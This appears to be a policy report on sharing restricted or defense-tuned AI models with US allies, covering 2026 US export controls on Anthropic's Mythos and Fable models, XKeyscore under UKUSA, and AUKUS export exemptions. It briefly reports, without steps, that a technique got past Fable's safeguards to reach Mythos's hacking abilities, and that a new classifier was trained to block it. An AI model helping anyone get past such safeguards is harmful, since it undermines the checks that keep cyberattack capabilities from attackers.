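Britain spent the next few days lobbying for an exemption. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* relays a Telegraph report in which one source gave Britain "zero chance" of special treatment. Officials in Washington indicated that any relief would probably apply globally, not to particular allies. City AM also reported that the administration had wanted to make Anthropic withdraw the models entirely while the government assessed them, and had not set out to target Britain or Europe. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, took the episode as evidence that the country needed more AI capability of its own. In Fortune's *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic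 AI* (2026), Canada's prime minister similarly warned against relying on a few American suppliers.

The question then came up at the G7 summit in France, which Britain and Canada attended as members. Leaders discussed giving "trusted partners" access to advanced American models, and one source said these partners could be countries or companies, according to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*. The White House said only that it had an open line of communication with its allies. No official publicly turned the G7 allies down, so the reported refusal relies on unnamed sources, though it is consistent with what Commerce did next.

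### The partial release and the lifting

On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter. It dropped the license requirement for Mythos 5 only for organizations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Anthropic described the approved group as US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

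In June, Commerce was in effect vetting employers. A British citizen employed by an American power company on the list could use Mythos 5, while a cleared analyst at Britain's cyber agency could not. An ally's security clearances made no difference unless its agency was on the list. Release markings on classified documents, by contrast, restrict access by nationality and government.

The less restricted model also became available again first. Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards, stayed unavailable until Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30. The government was evidently willing to let a short list of vetted users have the more dangerous model before letting the public use the safer one. This is mildly encouraging for anyone proposing to release a defense-tuned model, which would also have to rely on vetting because its refusals are already loosened.

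Lutnick attached three conditions to lifting the restrictions, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them, to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity to the government. Commerce could reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to meet the conditions or circumstances changed. The reporting condition could be a problem for an allied intelligence service that used a hosted Anthropic model to probe a foreign network. Anthropic's monitoring might flag that work as malicious, and the service would need to know beforehand whether it would be reported to Washington.

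Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless coding requests. It promised designated US agencies earlier access to new models, computing power for government research, and staff to work alongside government testers. It did not mention allied governments in any of those promises.

### The case for the directive and the case against

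The government argued that anyone who got past Fable's safeguards could use Mythos's hacking abilities, and that foreign militaries and intelligence services might do so. Officials also blamed Anthropic's conduct. One told Fox Business that the company's response to the problem had destroyed trust (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

Anthropic replied that the bypass was minor. In its tests, weaker models found the same software flaws, and every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit Fable had demonstrated. Dozens of security specialists, among them staff at Nvidia, Zoom and Mercedes-Benz, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. They argued that taking the tools away from legitimate researchers could leave Western networks less secure.

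The public evidence supports Anthropic's position on this bypass. But its results don't rule out a worse one, and the company expected that someone would eventually find a technique that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities. Officials who recalled a model because its safeguards might fail would scrutinize a model even more closely if the developer had removed some of its safeguards before release.

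Lawyers objected more to the method than to the aim. Brian Egan, a former State Department legal adviser, wrote in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* that Commerce regularly uses private "is informed" letters to tell a company that it needs a license for certain exports. It has sent them to chip companies about particular Chinese customers, but a letter covering every foreign national anywhere had no precedent. Egan added that nobody had explained why Commerce singled out Anthropic, and that the silence encouraged speculation about the company's quarrel with the Pentagon. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) pointed out that one department had judged Anthropic too dangerous for the government's own use, while another considered its models too dangerous for foreigners.

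Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examined the letter's two legal grounds. One was a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation against exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for that worry, but found no precedent for using a rule about particular countries to require licenses for every country, including allies.

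Its more consequential objection was about remote use. The letter treated access to a model over a network as an export. Commerce had taken the opposite view of cloud software in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, and a bill pending in Congress would give Commerce the power over remote access that the letter assumed it already had. If Commerce's earlier view is right, a developer could give a partner hosted access to an unclassified model without an export license. Under the letter's reading, the developer would need a license even if the weights stayed in Virginia.

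Nobody has settled the point. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, but Commerce lifted it within weeks. In Office of Representative Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, had already asked Lutnick for his evidence, his criteria, and the name of whoever could decide to restore access. They also asked whether he had skipped the interagency and public-notice steps that the 2018 law requires before officials list a new technology. Mayer Brown suggested that Commerce could instead publish a control with technical thresholds, so that developers and allies could work out in advance what needs a license.

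### Government approval of partner lists

After Commerce lifted the controls, no published rule required Anthropic to get permission before giving Mythos 5 to an ally. Even so, Anthropic restored the model only to US organizations and said it was coordinating with the government on international partners. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported on July 2 that the administration was keeping allies from the most powerful models. The European Commission said it was still seeking Mythos and had GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime.

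OpenAI had received similar treatment without a directive. In June it released GPT-5.6 first to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff this was "not our preferred long term model". OpenAI's treatment weakens the theory that the administration was only punishing Anthropic, though Anthropic received a legal order with penalties attached rather than a request.

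The White House had tried to influence these lists before June. In the spring, according to *US to evaluate upcoming models*, it opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos Preview to another 70 organizations, citing national security and doubts that the company had enough computing power to serve everyone.

By July this influence had reportedly become a requirement. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that Anthropic and OpenAI would need explicit government approval for the partner lists of their restricted cyber models. One source said officials would use Gold Eagle, a new White House clearinghouse for software flaws, to decide which companies could access new models. A White House official denied this, telling CNBC that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access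 to frontier AI* compared the denial with the events of June and concluded that the government had in practice taken over distribution.

The two accounts can both be true. The White House may issue no formal approvals, but a company that has just watched Commerce shut down a product in one evening may still treat an official's objection as final. For an ally, the effect is much the same as that of a formal refusal, except that an informal objection produces no written decision to appeal.

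An ally also cannot look up the criteria. An executive order of June 2 invited developers to show the government their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The threshold that determines which models the order covers is classified, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. In early August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies agreed at the White House to a voluntary review framework based on the order. The administration did not plan to publish the framework. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that the models covered, the thresholds and the list of trusted partners were unknown to the public and to much of the industry. An Australian contractor could therefore have no way to find out whether its government is on the list.

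### The request to delay British testing

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until US agencies had tested them. The request affected the part of the relationship where Britain had enjoyed the best access. Politico reported it on September 24, two days after President Trump met Prime Minister Andy Burnham at the United Nations, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

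A senior official told Politico that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement in June that both the US government and the British institute had tested Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. Anthropic didn't say who tested first, so the Americans may have had access before the British. But if the policy already existed, it didn't prevent the British institute from getting access before release.

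Anthropic appeared to comply. It did not give the institute Mythos 5.1, the next version of its restricted model, and announced that only a set of US organizations could use the model. It said it was working with the government to add domestic and international partners as quickly as possible.

On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had already dropped the request and that American developers could again give the institute early access. Reuters relayed the report in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), but got no immediate comment from the White House, OpenAI or Anthropic, so the evidence for the reversal is one newspaper's account. The reversal also covers only safety testing before release and does not give any British agency the right to use a model in its work.

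The stated reason for the delay would apply more strongly to a defense-tuned model. If officials want time to patch American networks before even a friendly laboratory sees a new model, they would probably want at least as much time before an allied intelligence service uses a more permissive one. An ally should therefore expect to receive an older version than US agencies are using, even when everyone in Washington favors the release.

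### Who has to agree

If Australia's signals intelligence agency asked for Claude Gov, Anthropic would first have to decide whether to supply it and which of its usage limits a foreign government must accept. It would also have to weigh the sale against its relations with an administration that has penalized it twice this year.

An American agency might have a say through its contract. If the Pentagon paid for a variant or supplied its training data, the contract may restrict who else can have it. If Anthropic built the model at its own expense and licensed it to the Pentagon, the Pentagon may have no contractual veto. These contracts are largely unpublished, so the Australians would need to ask at the start who owns what.

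A disclosure officer must approve the release of any classified military information in the package. That information might be limited to some test reports if the variant was trained only on unclassified material, but it would include the weights if the variant was trained on classified Pentagon data. In that case, the request could go to the National Disclosure Policy Committee.

The White House says it doesn't approve releases, and no statute plainly gives it that role for an unclassified model. But since June, no developer is known to have given an ally a restricted frontier model over White House objections, and Commerce can send another letter like Lutnick's. Anthropic could ask Commerce for an advisory opinion on whether the sale needs a license. The Australians would then have one answer in writing, though the White House could still object later.

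## The intelligence channel and the precedent of XKeyscore

The signals intelligence agencies of the five countries have their own channel for sharing technology, which is mostly secret and predates commercial AI by decades. The NSA used it to give its partners XKeyscore, a system for searching intercepted internet traffic. XKeyscore is the closest known precedent for sharing a defense-tuned model with these agencies, though it is a better precedent for letting their analysts use the model than for giving them the weights.

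### What the UKUSA agreement allows

The 1946 agreement between the United States and Britain is known as UKUSA. NSA's *UKUSA Agreement Release* describes how the two countries spent the next ten years drafting appendices on practical details, including their dealings with Australia, Canada and New Zealand. The most useful text on tools is in NSA's *New UKUSA Agreement* (1955), a set of papers that the agency declassified in 2010. The set includes a revision that officials from the NSA and GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had informally agreed on by October 1956. The current terms are secret and may differ.

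The revision has separate rules for products and methods. Each side sends the other all of its products, which include intercepted messages, broken codes and translations, and can withhold one only if the other agrees. Each side also shares its methods and techniques by default, but it can withhold one by giving notice and describing it well enough to convey its importance. A model that helps analysts work through intercepts seems closer to a method than a product. If so, the NSA could withhold one from GCHQ without GCHQ's consent, but it would have to disclose that the model existed.

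Agencies can also give, lend, sell or rent each other physical equipment. Under one clause, written with patented machines in mind, the agency receiving a device may have to pay royalties even if the agency supplying it has the right to use it without paying them. If the same logic applies to commercial AI, a US agency's license for Claude would not cover GCHQ, and Anthropic would have to agree to the transfer.

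The directors of the NSA and GCHQ settle technical arrangements between themselves. Australia, Canada and New Zealand were not parties to the agreement, but it does not class them as outsiders. Their agencies receive technical material if the director of the NSA or GCHQ judges it relevant to their work, and the agency that produced the material can attach restrictions. New Zealand's access to an American tool would therefore depend largely on the NSA's director. Washington and London each need the other's consent before sharing anything with actual outsiders, such as Germany.

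This channel is narrow because the agreement covers only communications intelligence, so it offers nothing to an Australian army planner or a British defense contractor. It also prohibits giving information derived from intercepts to anyone who would exploit it commercially, unless the other side consents. If the NSA further trained a commercial model on intercepts, some of them British, that clause could prevent what the model learned from being reused in the developer's own products.

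Sharing software was still normal decades later. In a paper on its relationship with Canada, NSA (2013) listed "software and resources" for collecting, processing and analyzing intelligence among the things it provided.

### What XKeyscore did and where it ran

*XKEYSCORE* (Marquis-Boire, Greenwald and Lee, 2015) published 48 classified documents about the system and explained how it worked. Servers at each collection site copied all the internet traffic the site intercepted. As of 2009, they kept the content for three to five days and the metadata, such as who contacted whom and when, for 30 to 45 days. An analyst could enter an email address, a phone number or a name and get emails, chats, web searches, webcam photos and passwords. Analysts could also search for a pattern of behavior without a name. One slide showed a query for everyone in Pakistan who visited certain German-language message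 boards.

In 2008, XKeyscore ran on more than 700 servers at about 150 sites, in countries including Britain, Australia, Japan and Brazil. GCHQ and its Australian, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts had access.

Those figures soon went out of date, and the largest installation was British. In an internal notice, NSA (2012) told its analysts that they could now search Tempora, GCHQ's own XKeyscore, which ran on more than 1,000 machines and processed over 40 billion pieces of content a day. It was more than ten times larger than the next biggest installation. The NSA had first tested it for five months with 300 analysts, who used it to produce more than 200 reports.

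The notice also required American analysts to keep up their training in British law and prove their skill with XKeyscore before they could get an account. Each query had to comply with both British and American law. GCHQ had thus taken an American tool, built a bigger version of it on its own intercepts, and given the Americans access on British conditions. Public documents reveal much less about who owned and controlled the servers in Australia and New Zealand.

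### New Zealand's searches on trade rivals

In 2013 New Zealand's trade minister, Tim Groser, was one of nine candidates to head the World Trade Organization. The Intercept (2015), working with the New Zealand Herald, obtained a top-secret document showing that the GCSB had used XKeyscore to monitor the contest. The agency wrote a "fingerprint", a saved combination of names and keywords, to pick out emails that mentioned Groser, the job and the surnames of his eight rivals, who came from Brazil, Costa Rica, Ghana, Indonesia, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico and South Korea. A second fingerprint targeted the Indonesian candidate, Mari Pangestu, and appears to have collected all kinds of internet traffic as well as email.

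Groser lost. The South Korean candidate, Taeho Bark, said he was not offended because he doubted the spying had affected the result. Andrew Little, who led New Zealand's Labour Party, called the spying "completely out of order" and complained to the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security.

The inspector-general found in *Report into Government Communications Security Bureau's process for determining its foreign intelligence* (Gwyn, 2017) that the GCSB had acted lawfully and properly. The law at the time let it gather foreign intelligence to advance New Zealand's economic well-being where this contributed to national security, and Cabinet had decided that Groser's candidacy was good for the country.

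Gwyn was less satisfied with how the decision came about. The GCSB's director personally offered Groser the help about two weeks before Cabinet nominated Groser, then passed the job straight to an operational manager. The government's list of intelligence requirements did not literally cover the campaign, and the director kept no record of why he thought it did. Gwyn recommended that the agency get a recorded government decision before taking on work outside the list, and that it document how it had dealt with any personal benefit to the person requesting the work.

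Gwyn chose not to confirm or disprove the leaked material. Her report establishes that the GCSB supplied intelligence for the campaign, but the evidence that it used XKeyscore comes from the leaked document. The fingerprint was last modified on May 6, although Gwyn found that the support had ended on April 26, when Groser dropped out of the running. Neither source explains the later change, which may have been housekeeping.

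Gwyn asked about New Zealand's law and its government's wishes, not whether the United States minded. A partner with a defense-tuned model and a contract permitting any use allowed by its own law could do something similar, including against countries friendly to the United States, such as South Korea. If American officials would object to that, they need to write a restriction into the agreement.

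### A forgotten system in a GCSB building

A second New Zealand inquiry found that even a well-drafted agreement can fail if nobody checks that it is being followed. *Inquiry into GCSB's hosting of a foreign capability* (Horsley, 2024) examined a signals intelligence system that a foreign partner agency had installed in a GCSB facility. Horsley did not name the partner or the system, and nothing identifies the system as XKeyscore. From 2013 to 2020, the system selected signals that the GCSB had collected and sent them to the partner, whose analysts combined them with other information to help locate distant targets, which could have supported military action.

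The agreement gave New Zealand's GCSB full knowledge of what the system was doing, access to the results and the right to refuse any task, but the partner could treat silence as consent. Horsley found at least 45 occasions on which someone had given the system a task, but a recorded purpose for only one. There were signs of further tasks, which the GCSB noticed only because the volume of data caused technical problems. Nobody audited the system or carried out the review due within two years, and it stopped because the equipment failed. Nobody appears to have told the minister about it, and by 2020 the agency's leaders did not know it existed.

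Another partner agency hosting the same system had written detailed procedures for approving tasks, so the arrangement could have worked. New Zealand's GCSB has since audited all its systems, including those of foreign partners, according to RNZ's *GCSB completes audit of systems, including capabilities of foreign partners* (2024).

A defense-tuned model could be in much the same position if an American supplier ran it on its own hardware inside an ally's building. The ally would need staff to read the logs, and a small agency might struggle to spare them.

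### Germany's data for software

The NSA also shared XKeyscore with Germany, which is outside the Five Eyes. Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, had used it since 2007, and the domestic service, the BfV, later received a test version. Die Zeit's *A Dubious Deal with the NSA* (2015) reported that the two sides took a year and a half to negotiate the BfV's terms. In return for the software, the BfV promised to "share all data relevant to NSA's mission" as far as possible. Die Zeit also published the agreement, dated April 2013. According to the newspaper's *XKeyscore* (2015), the promise covered data from surveillance under the G-10 law, which governs German wiretaps.

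The deal had little outside oversight. Defense One's *NSA Gave Germany Access to Powerful Internet Surveillance Tool* (2015) reports that Peter Schaar, Germany's data protection commissioner until 2013, said he had known nothing about it, and that the BfV's transfers to the NSA may have broken German law.

Sweden, Denmark and Japan also reportedly received XKeyscore. As with Meta's exception for Llama, access soon spread from the Five Eyes to other allies. If the UKUSA terms of the 1950s still applied, the NSA would have needed London's agreement before making the German deal, but it is not publicly known whether the NSA asked.

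The deal also shows that a partner may have to provide intelligence in exchange for a tool. German intercepts were the kind of benefit that American officials seek in return under disclosure policy, and a partner that wanted a defense-tuned model might face a similar request. Its parliament could object to sharing the intelligence even if it accepted the model.

### How XKeyscore became public

The public learned the details of XKeyscore from Edward Snowden, an American who worked for NSA contractors. He began downloading classified files in April 2012 while working for Dell. In March 2013 he took a job in Hawaii with the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton to get access to more of them. The first newspaper stories based on his files appeared that June, and the first public account of what XKeyscore did followed in July. By then at least one foreign service had been using it for six years.

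The files Snowden leaked exposed the partners' secrets as well as America's. For example, the notice about Tempora, which described Britain's largest XKeyscore installation, became public because the NSA had circulated it to its own staff. Even perfect security at GCHQ's own offices would not have prevented that leak. Partner governments therefore have as much reason to ask about American contractors as the US has to ask about the partners' contractors.

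The XKeyscore case undermines the assumption that a tool is secure as long as it stays at home, but it does not show that partners are safer. The NSA probably had many more people with access to XKeyscore documents than any partner did, so the first large leak was likely to come from the American side even if partner staff were just as likely to leak. Snowden also gave his files to journalists, which made the loss obvious. A partner's employee who sold the same files to Russia would have tried to hide it, and partner services have had spies in their ranks. An official who turns down an ally because of leaks should ask how much risk the ally would add to the risk the United States already runs with its own staff and contractors.

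### How far a search tool resembles a model

XKeyscore differs most from a defense-tuned model in what a thief would get. Snowden took documents that described XKeyscore, and a German broadcaster published excerpts of its source code in 2014, but neither gave readers a working surveillance system. Someone who copied all the software would still need intercepted traffic, which in practice means tapping major cables. The NSA could also cut a partner off from the shared network and leave it with only its own data.

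XKeyscore also had some use outside that network. The heads of the German services said their agencies used it to analyze data they had already collected. A hostile intelligence service with its own taps could have done the same with a stolen copy. A stolen model would be useful to many more people. Even a criminal group that had never intercepted anything could use it to translate stolen documents or help write malware.

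A stolen model would also lose value differently from XKeyscore. Marquis-Boire and colleagues noted that XKeyscore's hacking methods would have worked especially well in 2009, when less internet traffic was encrypted. The NSA's targets could make the tool less useful by changing how they communicated. A stolen model would only fall behind newer ones. Withholding updates would therefore put pressure on a partner that wanted to stay current but have little effect on a thief.

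XKeyscore is a closer match for a defense-tuned model in how honest users are supervised. Both need trained staff and regular updates, and both rely heavily on a record of what people ask. Kurt Opsahl, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, concluded from the documents that XKeyscore did not block improper searches and that auditors were supposed to catch them afterward. A defense-tuned model would refuse fewer requests, so it would also leave more misuse for auditors to catch.

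The quality of the auditing is disputed. Marquis-Boire and colleagues quoted Snowden as saying that most auditors were friends of the analysts, worked in the same office and had other duties. The NSA replied that its operations were subject to "multiple layers of stringent internal and external oversight". In a technical follow-up, The Intercept (2015) reported that system administrators appeared to share a single account, so the logs could not show which of them had made a change. A model's logs would have the same gap if its administrators shared a login. They would also be more sensitive than XKeyscore's, since a prompt can contain an entire secret document along with the analyst's question.

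The NSA could offer XKeyscore to a partner without asking a company, but it could offer an AI model that way only if it had built the model or held a license that allowed sharing.

XKeyscore is good evidence that Washington will let all four partners use a sensitive American tool for their own intelligence work, and that this can go on for years without a publicly known leak from any of them. It does little to show that the partners could keep copies of a model's weights safe, because none of them had held anything that would be as useful by itself to a thief. The Tempora arrangement would be the safest part to copy. One country would keep the model on its own machines and give accounts to trained analysts from the others, who would have to follow the host country's laws as well as their own.

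## The AUKUS channel and the companies it lets in

AUKUS is the more likely route for army planners and defense companies, who cannot use the signals intelligence channel. Three militaries have practiced exchanging AI models under its Pillar II, and companies can use the AUKUS exemption from arms-export licensing. The exemption admits far more organizations than the release of a defense-tuned model would need. It also excludes some of the classified intelligence technology that such a model most resembles.

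### Pillar II's work on AI

In April 2023, Australia, Britain and the United States used drones to practice identifying military vehicles at Upavon airfield in southern England. The teams swapped AI models between the countries' drones and retrained the models in flight, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners demonstrate advanced capabilities AI trial* (2023). Unmanned Systems Technology's *UK Hosts Inaugural AUKUS AI & Autonomy Trial* (2023) reported that more than 70 military staff, civilian officials and contractors took part and that they quickly updated the models to recognize new targets.

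The trial is a precedent for sharing models, since the weights must have passed between national systems. But these models recognized tanks and armored vehicles, so a thief who copied one would learn only which vehicles it could identify and perhaps how to fool it.

A follow-up in 2024 moved closer to combat use. The UK government's *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials* describes drones that let a human operator locate, disable and destroy targets on the ground, while a joint team retrained the AI and loaded it back onto the aircraft. Deloitte, Cambridge Consultants, Frazer Nash and other companies supported the British side, so private contractors have been involved in this work almost from the start.

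Pillar II's other long-running AI project helps aircraft find submarines. P-8A patrol planes drop sonobuoys, floating sensors that listen underwater, and the three countries wrote common algorithms to process what the sensors pick up. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS Defense Ministers Meeting Joint Statement* (December 2023) promised to deploy the algorithms, and the UK government's *AUKUS statement* (September 2024) reported the first deployment. Australia's own P-8As did not use them until July 2025, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Capability achievements*. That was 19 months after the promise, even though the tool was narrow and all three governments wanted it.

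More recent trials have mostly aimed to get the three countries' machines working together. In March 2026, on Salisbury Plain in England, a shared command hub passed drone and sensor data between the partners in near real time. The Royal Navy's *AUKUS nations to build on last year's successes* (2026) set out plans for a common approach to the software that commands uncrewed systems. Singsit's *AUKUS partners test autonomous maritime systems off California* (2026) reported that the three navies were testing crewed and autonomous systems off Southern California in October.

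No publicly known Pillar II project involves a general language model, although the ministers said in 2023 that many of the activities were classified. A newer arrangement without Australia might suit such a model better. In September 2026 Britain and the United States announced a partnership between the British defense ministry's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. According to Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026), it will work on protecting infrastructure and on systems that the two militaries can use together. That description includes no commitment to supply Britain with a defense-tuned model, but the two offices would be obvious ones to negotiate such a deal.

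### What changed after the reviews

All three governments have reviewed AUKUS, but none has published its review. According to Parallel Parliament's *AUKUS* (2026), a British minister told Parliament in May 2026 that the government had withheld its review to protect the confidentiality of the people consulted. Outsiders can therefore only infer how the American review affected Pillar II from what happened afterward.

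The pact survived, and its defence ministers spoke of going "full steam ahead" in the UK government's *AUKUS Defence Ministers’ Meeting Trilateral Joint Statement* (2025), issued at the Pentagon that December. On May 30, 2026, they announced Pillar II's first "signature project", which will develop payloads and supporting systems for uncrewed undersea vehicles and start delivering them in 2027. In the same announcement, which the Australian Naval Institute republished as *Joint Statement, AUKUS Defence Ministers’ Meeting*, they also promised to narrow the list of technologies that the AUKUS exemption leaves out.

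Autonomy and AI remain among Pillar II's official subjects, but its priority is now hardware that can be delivered soon. This fits earlier criticism of Pillar II. The House of Commons Defence Committee's *8th Report* (2026) counted stalled progress on Pillar II among the threats to AUKUS, according to a summary by Beyond the Vote (2026), a site that tracks Parliament. *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026), from the Australian defense think tank ASPI, credits Pillar II with setting up useful ways to cooperate and experiment, but says people will ultimately judge it by what it delivers. Anyone proposing a defense-tuned model for Pillar II would be asking for a new and contentious project just as ministers want quick results from undersea drones.

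A company can use the exemption without a Pillar II project, so the exemption is the more practical part of AUKUS for this decision.

### The exemption step by step

The AUKUS exemption is section 126.7 of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the State Department's arms-export rules. It took effect on September 1, 2024, and applies only to models those rules cover. Whether they cover model weights is unsettled. If they don't, the Commerce Department's export rules would apply. Commerce loosened those rules for Britain and Australia in April 2024, but its June 2026 directive on Anthropic's models applied to both countries.

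The current text, in eCFR's *Exemptions for defense trade and cooperation*, sets several conditions. The item must go to, or move within, the territory of the three countries. The sender and the recipient must each be one of the following:

- a US company or person registered with the State Department and eligible to export
- a national government department or agency of any of the three countries
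- an authorized user, meaning a British or Australian organization approved to receive items under the exemption

The item must not appear on the Excluded Technology List. Its value must stay below the level that requires the State Department to notify Congress, and the deal must not involve manufacturing significant military equipment abroad. The State Department tells exporters to calculate the value of each shipment, which is easy for radar parts but awkward for model weights, which cost almost nothing to copy. The sender must also attach a standard notice that the item is under US export control.

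To become an authorized user, a British or Australian organization applies through its own government and signs terms that bind it to American rules on disclosure and onward transfer. Its government vets it, and then the United States runs its own checks before approving it. American companies need only register with the State Department. State governments, universities and companies in Australia must be on the list of authorized users, but national departments need not be, because a December 2025 amendment made them eligible automatically.

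**The excluded list.** Each entry on the list describes the part of a category of the US Munitions List, the State Department's catalog of controlled arms, that the exemption does not cover. Much of the list concerns missiles, anti-tamper features and submarine technology. For a defense-tuned model, the most important entry is probably Category XI(b), which includes electronic systems and software specially designed for intelligence purposes. The exemption excludes classified items in that category, along with classified data and services directly related to them. A classified model built to sift intercepted messages could well fall under this entry, though the State Department has not publicly said so.

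The US State Department's final rule, *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), discusses an American company that advises Australia's defense department on a classified item in this category. If the advice counts as a classified service, the company needs State's approval even if it sends no American equipment or data. But using classified information does not by itself make a service classified, so an American engineer might be able to use the exemption to help install an unclassified model in a secret Australian facility.

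The State Department checked three months of license requests for Australia and Britain against the excluded list and estimated that the list would keep about 18% of them outside the exemption. The department decided those requests in an average of 16.6 days.

The exemption can cover a classified item that the list does not exclude, but it waives only the license, so the disclosure officer must still give approval. The American sender must still follow US security rules for contractors that hold classified material, and British and Australian recipients must follow their own governments' security standards.

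**Staff with a second nationality.** American arms rules can treat showing an item to a foreign employee as a transfer to every country whose citizenship that person holds. Without some relief, a British company could receive a model lawfully and break the rules by letting a British-Indian engineer open it. For classified items, a provision created alongside the exemption waives approval for someone who:

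- is a citizen of Britain or Australia and of another country
- holds a clearance from one of the three governments at the equivalent of US secret or above
- works for an authorized user or an eligible government department

An Australian-American also counts as a dual national. For unclassified items, a separate exemption covers both dual nationals and employees who are citizens only of a third country, and State confirmed that it does not require a security clearance. A New Zealander working in Sydney without Australian citizenship could use an unclassified model under that exemption if the other conditions were met. The provision for classified items would not cover that employee, even with an Australian clearance. American officials rely on British and Australian vetting to judge whether a second nationality is a problem.

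### British and Australian rules

The American exemption does not determine whether an item may leave Britain or Australia. Both countries changed their own laws in 2024. From September 1, Australia let organizations send most military and dual-use goods and technology to Britain and the United States without a permit. Britain issued an open general licence, a standing permission that any qualifying exporter can use.

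Each of the three countries keeps an excluded list, and the State Department says the lists will never match perfectly because the countries' laws differ. So a model that entered Australia without an American license might still need an Australian permit to go on to Britain.

Permits have not disappeared. The Australian Department of Defence's *Defence Export Controls Summary Report* (2026) shows 53 permits for military items with end users in the United States in the last three months of 2025, and 25 for Britain. Exporters chose to apply for some of these permits. In the department's *Defence Export Controls Compliance What you need to know responses to questions* (2026), the regulator said it does not reject an application just because the exemption might apply, although one exporter complained that being steered toward the exemption delayed permits.

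Later changes have made it easier to support forces abroad. The December 2025 amendment added a separate American exemption for on-site support to any of the three countries' armed forces. It allows items first exported under a license or other approval to be passed along without a new license. A contractor using the exemption must be embedded with those forces or working alongside them. Britain made a similar change in April 2026, when the Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2026/10* (2026) extended its open licence to the three countries' armed forces wherever they deploy.

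In August 2026 the Australian government described an exchange of letters with Washington in which both defense departments said they expect companies to use the exemptions where they can. The Australian Department of Defence's *Utilising licence free environment to support projects under AUKUS* (2026) says the letters do not change the law. They may still help an exporter who has a lawful option but is afraid to use it.

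### A model passes through two companies

Suppose an American contractor wants to send the weights of an unclassified defense-tuned model to an Australian prime contractor, the company that holds the main contract with Australia's military. That company then needs to pass them to a subcontractor that will connect the model to a maintenance database. Assume the State Department's arms rules cover the model, its developer has agreed to both transfers, and the White House has not objected.

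Two governments vetted the prime when it became an authorized user, but neither reviews the transfer when it happens. The American contractor itself certifies that the prime is still on the list, that the weights are going to Australia, that the excluded list does not cover them and that the transfer's value is low enough.

The prime then makes the same checks on the subcontractor. If the subcontractor is an authorized user, the weights can move without a license. The exemption does not require the prime to tell the American contractor, though their contract might. If the subcontractor is not an authorized user, the exemption does not apply, however small the subcontractor's role, and the companies need a license or another authorization.

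Next the subcontractor has to work out which employees may use the model and where it may send the weights. If its overnight support team is in Auckland, the exemption would not cover giving that team a copy, because New Zealand is outside the three countries.

| Step | Who checks | What they check |
|---|---|---|
| Prime and subcontractor enroll | Australian government, then the United States | The organization, before any particular transfer |
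| American contractor sends weights to the prime | American contractor | The recipient's status, place, excluded list and value |
| Prime sends weights to the subcontractor | Prime | The same points, plus any Australian rules |
| Subcontractor gives staff access | Subcontractor | Nationality, and clearance if the model is classified |
| Subcontractor sends weights outside the three countries | State Department, unless another exemption applies | The new recipient and its intended use |

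If the subcontractor trains the model further, American export controls probably still apply. Authorized users sign terms under which an item made from technical data or services exported under the exemption remains subject to American rules on onward transfer. An improved Australian version would therefore probably need American permission before going to Japan, whoever paid for the improvement.

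If the model were classified, a disclosure officer would also have to approve the release, the exporter would have to confirm that none of the classified entries on the excluded list applied, and both Australian companies would need suitable premises and cleared staff. Failing to meet any of these requirements could stop the transfer, even though both companies were authorized users.

The State Department can use company records to reconstruct such transfers later. It dropped a record-keeping clause from the draft exemption because its general record-keeping rules already applied (Federal Register, 2024). An investigator could ask both companies for their records, but would see only the copies that somebody had recorded.

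### How many people the exemption reaches

Airforce Technology reported that in May 2025 Britain had 98 authorized users, with another 171 organizations waiting for approval, and Australia had 344. This is the latest known breakdown by country. Australia was ahead largely because it could transfer members from an older treaty scheme. By December 2025 the State Department counted more than 700 authorized users across the two countries. Squire Patton Boggs' *AUKUS announces first Pillar II signature project* gave the same total after the ministers' meeting in May 2026.

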